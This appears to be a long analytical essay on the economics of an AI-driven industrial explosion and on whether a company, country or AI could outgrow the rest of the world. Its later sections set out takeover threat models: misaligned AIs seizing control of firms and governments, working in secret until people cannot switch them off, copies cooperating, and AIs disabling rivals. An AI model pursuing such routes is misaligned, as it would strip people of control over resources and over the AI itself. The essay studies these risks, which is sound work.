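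The formula has no term for new ideas or intelligence. It gives steady exponential growth, with every doubling taking the same amount of time. When the software loop's returns are high, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Ordinary economic statistics give a similar answer. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a model of the US economy in which capital is worth two and a half years of output (GDP, which excludes materials used up in production), 5% of capital wears out each year, and people invest 20% of output. Growth is then 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If people invested everything, and new machines were as productive as the old ones, growth would be 1/2.5 − 0.05, or 35% a year, and output would double every two years. No country could manage that today, because each extra machine would have fewer workers to run it and would add less than the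 one before.

### From one good to hundreds of industries

In a real economy, one kind of good cannot be turned into another. A steel mill needs ore, electricity and machinery, the machinery industry needs steel, and a shortage of any one of these limits the output of the others. In work published in 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries in an economy can grow together.

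The calculation needs three tables. A lists what each industry uses up per dollar of output, B lists the equipment and buildings it must have, and D lists how much of that equipment and those buildings it must replace each year. Let x be the list of every industry's output. If nobody consumes anything and the economy reinvests all of its output, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The terms on the right are the goods that production uses up, the replacements for worn-out capital, and the new capital that every industry needs to grow at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which some mix of industries, all with positive output, satisfies the equation. The equation reduces to the earlier formula when there is only one industry. Solving it for several industries also gives the mix that can sustain the maximum rate.

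Governments already collect most of the data needed to estimate how fast automated industry could grow. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. American military planners later used them to study how fast industry could rearm.

### What Binder found

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the von Neumann rate for the United States. He uses the 2017 input-output tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors, and official figures on each sector's capital, how fast it wears out and how fully plants use it. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that technology is otherwise fixed, so every industry produces as it did in 2017.

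He starts with free labour and then adds costs one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Plants run as they do now | Staff around the clock, with normal downtime | Every plant runs every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
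| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder thinks an autonomous economy would fall between the last two columns. Even in the slowest case in the table, output doubles every three years, whereas world output now takes about twenty-five years to double.

The cost of machine labour is more uncertain than the table suggests. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes a quadrillion calculations a second, so one server costing $425,000 (including its share of the data centre) replaces more than a hundred workers. The brain estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. When Binder makes robots and computing ten times as expensive, growth with round-the-clock staffing falls from 79% to 46% a year, before he adds any of the later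 costs. He writes elsewhere that a tenfold increase would not make a significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Even at 46% a year, the economy would double in eighteen months.

Declining ore quality would slow growth only slightly. Mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% metal in 1900 to about 0.5% now, and further growth would push miners to still poorer deposits. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. Combined with smaller increases for iron and other ores, this would take only about two percentage points off the growth rate, because mining is such a small part of the economy.

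Oil is a bigger problem. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. The table's only adjustment for more expensive energy is to double the capital that mining and drilling need. When Binder instead replaces fossil fuels entirely, growth drops from 79% a year to 50% with nuclear power and 45% with solar power and batteries, before accounting for delays or consumption. The solar figure is probably too high because it includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The 1.2-year doubling time therefore describes an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel, and a clean economy would take closer to two years to double.

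Construction delays reduce growth more when the economy is growing quickly. Steel that sits in a half-built factory for two years could have gone into machines that more than doubled in number over that time. Binder assumes that materials for buildings wait an average of six months before they become useful, which corresponds to a construction time of about a year. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. If the average wait were two years, growth would fall from 79% to about 48% a year.

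Results are similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, including the United States, using coarser data. Doubling times ranged from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable.

### The first doubling takes longest

These rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. For the American economy to reach that mix, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%, metal production from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. That expansion has to come first, and it has to be done with the few machine tools that already exist.

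Binder models this transition with a simpler, 71-sector version of the tables. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. It grows slowly at first because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the early years, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would reopen and might well hire more people than before while the boom lasted.

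If total output kept pace with electricity, an industrial explosion would begin as a slow takeoff by Christiano's measure.

### Why industry would probably follow software

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and an earpiece so that an AI could watch the job and give instructions, while other copies of the AI planned the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better-directed workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. They base this guess on today's gaps between average and excellent workers and firms, and AI may not be able to close all of them.

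In the second stage, which Binder models, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the third, machines become very small, because small things are quicker to build. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as a limit on how fast machines might eventually reproduce. No existing technology comes close to that speed, and the argument for a resource takeover does not depend on this stage.

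They expect automated industry to start growing after an intelligence explosion, and to grow more slowly at first. Office work leaves behind documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. AI research also involves a narrower range of tasks than the world's manual jobs, and it takes place entirely on computers. Once a company has trained a capable model, it can run millions of copies right away, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

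These are good reasons to expect software to come first, but they don't show that it has to. If the software loop stopped, the same robots could still build the same factories. A weak loop might delay the industrial explosion, since companies would take longer to develop AI that can control robots well.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. They note that American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. They add that running factories day and night with better management would shorten it. Their estimate is similar to Binder's but does not independently support it, since they thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the method.

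Unlike Binder, they assume the technology improves with practice. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles between one and ten times, and for robots they expect this to take between one and five doublings. When robots become half as expensive to make, their number grows twice as fast. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first nine doublings then take five and a quarter years instead of nine, and the number of robots rises about five-hundredfold. The cost data come from industries run by people, so this acceleration does not depend on superhuman AI.

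### The weak-links objection

Many economists expect far less growth from AI. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He expects the true figure to be below 0.53%, because AI learns poorly in tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Binder replies that this kind of estimate essentially assumes that AI stays at its 2023 level for a decade. Acemoglu is also forecasting what AI will do in the next ten years, whereas Binder calculates what would happen if it could do everything.

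A more direct challenge comes from Jones and Tonetti, who are economists at Stanford. They treat production as a chain of tasks that are all essential. If one link is weak, strengthening the others helps only a little, just as a bakery with an infinite supply of flour still needs ovens. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, which is low. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would be

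(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its present level. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, and infinite productivity there would raise output by only about 18%.

That last figure assumes that the office workers whose jobs disappear do not take up any of the work that remains. Binder assumes that they do. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. Some of them could not, at least not quickly, because an accountant would need training to rewire a building. The true figure is presumably between the two, and closer to Binder's the more time people have to retrain.

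Jones and Tonetti also model how automation might spread. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, and annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. In another, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in this version becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In a reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites a figure of 13% by 2040 for the fast scenario and argues for at least 30%, saying that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

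The historical measurements behind these scenarios are sensitive to assumptions about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, that gap shrinks to 0.1 points. The slow scenario might therefore be too fast or too slow, and the historical data are not enough to tell which.

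There is much less disagreement about what happens after full automation. Once machines do every task, Jones and Tonetti's model behaves like the one-good economy above, and growth explodes. They disagree with Binder mostly about how long it will take to automate the last human tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) states the pessimistic view precisely: even with unlimited computing power, an economy still needs human labour if even one essential physical task can't be automated at any price.

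The weak-links argument is a strong objection to explosive GDP growth but a weaker one to explosive industrial growth, because industry doesn't depend on every task that the wider economy does. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sport. A steel mill needs none of these, so they could hold down GDP for decades while the output of steel, chips and weapons grew without limit. Someone trying to take over the world's productive resources would care more about that output than about GDP. Jones and Tonetti also list rewiring a renovated building, which is a bigger problem for Binder's case because an industrial explosion would need a great deal of electrical work.

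Growth might also speed up a good deal before robots are ready. The most extreme scenario in Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) has AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, with output growing 15% a year. They liken it to accounts such as *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. The model leaves out advances in robotics, and faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity, so nearly all the extra growth comes from AI doing ordinary office work. They present the scenario as an illustration and give it no probability. They also say that the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, and that including it would make research matter more.

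*The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts an intelligence explosion but expects economic growth to be orders of magnitude slower than the boldest forecasts. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may hasten the dangers of AI even as they delay its benefits, because an attacker can do enormous damage by breaking one essential link, such as the financial system. An AI might therefore be able to cripple an economy even if it could not run it.

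### Chips, customers and the law

Other critics accept full automation but argue that something else would run short. The most plausible candidate is advanced chips, whose factories are extraordinarily complex and take a long time to build. One reader commented under *The AI Industrial Explosion* that chips might limit growth by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder was sceptical, because data centres account for only about 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy, and builders can compensate for long delays by starting more factories earlier. He admitted that he had not looked into it in detail and that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This gap matters because even a tiny industry can stop the rest of the economy from growing if it cannot expand.

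Another reader doubted that demand could keep up. If people own the factories, the reader argued, output can't grow faster than their desire for more goods, and people want only so many cars. Others answered that rival countries could put any amount of output into an arms race, and that rulers could spend without limit on remaking the world to suit an ideology. The forecast therefore depends heavily on motives. Consumer demand probably would not double industrial output every year for long, but military demand might, and so might an AI with its own plans for the factories.

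Companies have often taken decades to make full use of a new technology, which is a common reason to doubt forecasts of rapid growth. Binder thinks slow adoption would only delay the explosion. He says a few years of adoption hardly matter next to the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive, which might be 2030 or 2050. This is a fair answer to whether the explosion will ever happen, but it is less convincing on whether people will have time to respond, because they may notice what is going on during those few years.

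Governments could also forbid automation. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on growth, does not yet include laws against automating particular occupations. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it. He argues that an automated economy could arise almost anywhere and would make its host country so rich that some country would eventually allow it.

But Binder's calculation concerns a large, closed economy that already has hundreds of industries, from iron mining to electronics. A small country that welcomed the robots would have to import most of its first machines and nearly all of its chips, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. To prevent rapid growth, though, they would have to keep refusing, and the large industrial countries would have to resist welcoming the robots themselves.

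### What the calculation takes for granted

Binder makes the very large assumption that AI can already do all the work. By his own account, current systems are not close to this. Robots in 2026 can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are far from being able to build a chip factory. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

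Binder argues that physical skill will follow soon after cognitive skill. An AI that could do every remote job would have to be good at animation and mechanical engineering, and so at spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He says the machinery is already adequate. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook. These examples show that a skilled operator can do a great deal with crude hands, but not how soon AI will become one. The shortage of data that Davidson and Hadshar describe is a reason to expect a wait.

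Binder describes a world with human-level AI everywhere and no further progress in AI. But an AI that can do every job can also do AI research, so that world would last only if the software loop turned out to be weak. If the loop were strong, industry would grow faster than he calculates. His figures are therefore most useful if the sceptics are right about the intelligence explosion, and even then output could double every year or two.

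The calculation also leaves out who controls the machines, so Binder's growth rates would be the same whether shareholders, a government or a misaligned AI gave the orders. He models the transition as if a single planner decided where every investment goes, but only to simplify the mathematics. Binder himself worries about human rulers who no longer need their citizens.

Robots are part of a resource takeover only if an AI directs them and people cannot take them back. A company that owns ten million robots and can switch them off has only made a very large investment. A takeover could begin while there are still hardly any robots, since AI already directs human workers in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. It could also never happen, however fast the factories multiply, if their owners can still dismiss the AI that runs them.

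## Whether a leader could outgrow everyone else

If industry in every country doubled each year, each country's share of world industry would stay the same. Growth leads to dominance only if someone keeps growing faster than everyone else. Models of an AI race don't always explain how that would happen. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, takes the winner's advantage as an input that can be anything from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). The size of this advantage depends largely on whether growth accelerates and how quickly rivals can copy the leader.

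### Equal growth and accelerating growth

If one economy is twice the size of another and both grow at 3% a year, then after a century both will be about nineteen times their original size, and the first will still be twice the size of the second.

Binder's automated economy has the same property, because with fixed technology it too grows at a constant rate. If output doubled every year, a country that automated three years before an equal rival would become eight times as large as the rival. The ratio would stop rising once the rival also automated and began doubling every year.

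Shares diverge when a larger economy also grows at a faster rate. In the simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its own output, perhaps because more output pays for more research. Then dY/dt = kY², and the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is how strongly size speeds up growth. The table uses k = 0.01, with the leader starting at 2 and the follower at 1.

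| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

The follower keeps speeding up and stays exactly 50 time units behind the leader, but the leader grows by more and more over that interval. The follower reaches 2, where the leader began, at t = 50. It would reach 10, where the leader was at t = 40, at t = 90. Like the equation for software, the formula reaches infinity at a definite time (t = 50 for the leader), so it can hold only for a limited period.

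### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could gain such an advantage even without an intelligence explosion. Many people used to argue that this was impossible because the project's rivals would always be only slightly behind. Kokotajlo granted Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble an Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster, and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

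He first argued from military history that a thirty-year lead seemed to be enough for world domination. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress ran ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

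Kokotajlo argued that one project could keep such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project can use every public discovery plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, even if its rivals together make more discoveries. Leaks could close the gap, but he expected people to keep leaking and spying at roughly the usual human pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to make its own. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought one company could guard its secrets better than a whole economy could.

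A few months later he realised that a key step was wrong, and he explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas, the number of discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks, with a clock-time lead, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

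Suppose a follower gains ten ideas a year and lacks thirty that the leader has, so it is three years behind. Progress then speeds up about tenfold. Each year both projects get ninety new public ideas, the leader finds ten more of its own, and the follower finds eight. After three years the leader is thirty-six ideas ahead, but the follower now gains ninety-eight ideas a year, so it could gain thirty-six in less than five months.

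The lead needed for domination also shrinks when progress speeds up, from thirty years to three in this example. But three years at the new pace yields about three hundred ideas, the same as thirty years at the old one. The leader is thirty-six ideas ahead, and faster progress has hardly brought it any closer to ruling the world.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds ahead of the other. The distance between them grows while the lead stays at three seconds, just as the lag in the table stays at 50. Public progress is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, its lead still grows slightly in metres but shrinks sharply in seconds.

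Despite his partial retraction, he still thinks that shorter leads become decisive as progress speeds up, and that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it made about 30% of the strategically relevant progress itself at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The main question is therefore how much of the leader's progress comes from its own work. Most of it comes from elsewhere in a gradual takeoff spread across many companies and countries, but nearly all of it could be the leader's own in a software intelligence explosion inside one lab.

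### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson applied the accelerating-growth argument to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. A country that outgrew everyone else could become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson assumes human-level AI that can do both physical and intellectual work. Because labour would no longer be scarce, he expects growth to accelerate until the economy doubles every couple of years or faster. If each country's growth depends on its own size, the largest one eventually produces more than 99% of world output.

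This simple version no longer holds once countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries producing the rest traded freely with one another, they would act as a single larger economy and outgrow the US. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the US past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the US about 70%. (The US share is already about a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the US share would be 73%.) For a single country, this step assumes much of what the argument is meant to show, because American output would first have to triple relative to everyone else's. The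 US and its allies could skip this step as a bloc, since together they already produce more than half.

No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes many essential steps in different countries. If the US lost access to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt everyone. If output fell to a third of its level everywhere, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could use that position to bargain for better terms, or decouple gradually. And if its output is doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss.

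This reply's weak point is its assumption that everyone suffers equally. A country with abundant AI and few factories might lose more than its suppliers. Davidson has since pointed out that a company like ASML could wait six months and do business with whoever comes second in AI.

He finds the hardest objection to answer is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying, leaks or theft. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved American training methods for its R1 model, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Chips, phones and robots are even harder to keep secret, because a rival can buy one and take it apart.

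Commercial incentives strengthen diffusion further. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the US, and AI is worth most when combined with them. American companies would therefore compete to have their AI direct German workers in German factories, and the resulting robots would build the next generation there. The US government could ban such sales, but it would give up enormous revenue and might lose the business to Chinese companies. Davidson sees two main ways a leader could still outgrow everyone else. A small group might seize power in the US and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or the US and its allies might extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

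People might also refuse to start the process because of the precedent it sets. If fifty-one of a hundred people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other forty-nine, twenty-six of the winners could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second answer is stronger, but it applies only to a single country, which is less likely than a bloc to start with more than half of world output.

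Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop diffusion, but he is unsure whether any country would.

### Is a lead of a few months enough?

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overrates diffusion. Engineers work at human speed when they reverse-engineer a foreign product and retool a factory to copy it. If the leader is progressing a hundred times faster than normal, the copy is obsolete before it goes on sale. Human spies also have nobody to recruit in a company whose researchers are all AI systems. Kokotajlo calculates that six months at a hundred times the normal pace would produce a fifty-year lead in military technology. He thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could outgrow the rest of the world as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

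Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying at least as much as invention, because someone copying a product starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo had been imagining rivals with human engineers or much weaker AI, while Davidson had been imagining rivals with AI nearly as good as the leader's, either their own or rented from the leader's companies. Davidson accepted that a rival with much weaker AI might copy too slowly to catch up.

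Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about timing. Davidson thinks the software explosion might fizzle out while industry still has years of growth ahead, which would give followers time to get comparable AI and share in that growth. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, and thinks the leader could control more than half of the capital that matters before a six-month lead runs out. He puts the probability that superintelligent AI would develop something as powerful as self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months at between 5% and 50%.

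Even Kokotajlo's version depends on an intelligence explosion. In a gradual takeoff at ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of normal progress, far less than the thirty years in his 2019 argument.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that harnessed the rest would have a far larger economy than everyone else combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the major challenges that advanced AI could bring.

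But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, leaving its share unchanged. Davidson thinks it plausible, though unclear, that the first to arrive could take much more. Even proportional shares could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country's better technology gives it 90% of world output. Its rivals will catch up when technology reaches its limits, but that won't help them much if the country has already claimed 90% of the solar system. Unless arriving first brings a large advantage, though, expanding into space would only secure dominance already won on Earth.

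### The one-company calculation

A company starts with far less than a country, but Davidson considers it "surprisingly plausible", though still unlikely, that one could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, but hardly any of its factories.

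The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company can't buy that much, since even $1 trillion a year would be more than the US government spends on physical capital. Davidson therefore generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build more machines. This capital has to double about 8.6 times (log₂ 400) to overtake the rest of the world. The table also includes a company that starts with $10 trillion.

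| Doubling time of capital | Time to reach $400 trillion from $1 trillion | From $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 5.3 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 5.3 years |

These figures hold everyone else's capital still. If rival capital doubled just as fast, the company would never overtake it.

Davidson gives the company nine months before a competitor automates its own research, so its capital would have to double about once a month to outgrow everyone else. He and Hadshar expected it to double yearly at first, which would be far too slow even with falling costs, so he thought the company probably wouldn't succeed.

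A single company that relies on growth alone therefore needs something close to an intelligence explosion. With yearly doublings, it would have to keep its AI monopoly for more than eight years, despite theft, antitrust cases and a government with strong security reasons to step in. Doubling every month would require much better technology very quickly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a more gradual route, in which AI that merely replaces human workers gives its developer a large economic lead, which the developer might convert into stable control. Given the figures above, a company would probably also need political or military power to do so.

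Davidson later revised his view in the company's favour. He now thinks the calculation should start with the AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, which would be far more capable than the first human-level AI. This makes very short doubling times more plausible, but it also means the argument assumes an intelligence explosion.

### How quickly AI spreads today

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread. For each one, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a public proprietary model first reaching the same score and the open-weight model becoming available. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind, and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight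 AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla.

The leading American companies are even closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026, and that Google was closer to them than it had been since February.

The lag is longer in hacking, which would matter more in a conflict than most of the skills on a general index. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a July test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Barry found a gap of about half a year in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has followed the gap for longer, estimates in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to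 Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was four to seven months as of July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and that it has broadly held since.

Leads measured in months are therefore short and, at least in hacking, have been shrinking, as one would expect from Kokotajlo's retraction. But AI progress also seems to have sped up, so a three-month lag may now represent as much progress as a longer one did in 2025. All these figures also compare public releases, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company trying to outgrow the world would presumably stop releasing its best work.

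Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons why followers stay close to the leader. Advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it. A follower can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, and it may also be able to steal that model. On a five-level security scale, people generally place AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that being one step ahead would be decisive. A leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead, which is much harder when rivals can keep copying.

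American companies also give away some of their models. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model, which Raschka places about six months behind the frontier. To stop diffusion, a government would have had to forbid such releases.

But a rival that copies a model still needs chips to run it. With the same model and a tenth of the chips, it would have roughly a tenth of the AI workforce. The US government has therefore concentrated on chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Davidson thought this sort of control might help a bloc pull ahead, but the rule is too new to have affected any of the lags above.

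Earlier export controls did not keep all restricted chips out of China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. The same issue reports that China is more exposed than the US to disruptions in the chip supply. Tighter controls could therefore widen the gap between the two countries in the amount of AI labour, even if the gap in model quality stayed at a few months.

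### When the leader is an AI

Diffusion may hold back a misaligned AI less than it holds back a company or a country. If a rival steals a company's model, the company loses part of its lead, but the AI may lose nothing, because copies of it now work for both sides. If those copies share the same goals, they might also cooperate more reliably than the members of an alliance and have less reason to worry about setting a precedent.

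An AI might also take over a lead that someone else has built. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines AI systems gaining control of the company that built or bought them, and the company then gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". The AI systems would then be running the country without having had to outgrow it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country has a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes this harder.

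In other ways an AI is worse off than a company, which can own factories openly, sue thieves and call the police. Until a misaligned AI has secured control, it has to work through people or in secret, and people who notice what it is doing may switch it off. If it needed eight years of growth, as in the one-company calculation, people would have a long time to notice.

### One winner or many

Several powerful AI systems might coexist, or one might disable the rest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled a contest between two AIs using four lengths of time. Takeoff time, T, is how long each AI takes to become free to act and able to attack or defend. The lag, L, is how long after the first AI the second begins takeoff. After takeoff, an AI needs time A to carry out an attack or time D to complete a defence.

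The first AI can strike at time T + A, and the second has its defences ready at L + T + D. The first therefore wins outright if

A < L + D

Takeoff time appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, then the first AI wins easily. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the second AI is ready in time and both survive. In this model, a ten-year takeoff has the same result as a ten-day one, provided both AIs take equally long and the lag, attack time and defence time don't change.

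Attack and defence times probably wouldn't stay the same. An intelligence explosion might produce AI that could prepare an attack in days instead of months, while the second project remained just as far behind on the calendar. That would favour a single winner. Scarce resources have the opposite effect in an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. The first AI needs 100 units of time to attack. The second arrives 51 units later and needs 50 to prepare its defence, so it is ready at 101, one unit too late. If scarcity makes attack and defence both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units and the second AI is ready at 126, before the attack is complete. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff matters again if attacks succeed only with some probability.

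With two AIs, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a single winner is fairly likely, partly because hacking favours the attacker when neither side has invested much. A single winner is less likely with more contenders, because an attacker has to beat every rival and divide its resources among them, and an AI that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself. The model leaves out bargaining and assumes that a successful attack disables its target permanently. That assumption fits computer intrusion better than conventional war, and they recommend other models for a conflict between AI and humanity.

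*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead predicts that even if several AIs arrive together, differences in their intelligence will probably compound through extra computing power and self-improvement until one may dominate. This argument also relies on accelerating growth and faces the same objection, that the differences might not compound if the AIs could easily copy one another.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with many AIs than with one. If one AI in ten shared human values, a single winner would have only a 10% chance of sharing them, while a large population would almost certainly include some allies. But *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that people would lose power and access to resources even under a lasting balance between rival AIs. A resource takeover does not require a single winner, since many competing AIs could between them take all of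 the world's factories.

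## Whether many human-level AIs could take resources by force of numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs about as capable as people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He asked readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. That would be alarming even if none of them were a genius, and he thought a similar population of AIs should worry us for the same reason.

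Karnofsky imagines AIs that have no bodies but can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. In this section, "human-level AI" has the same meaning. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it, so his conclusion is about whether they could win and gives no reason to think they would try.

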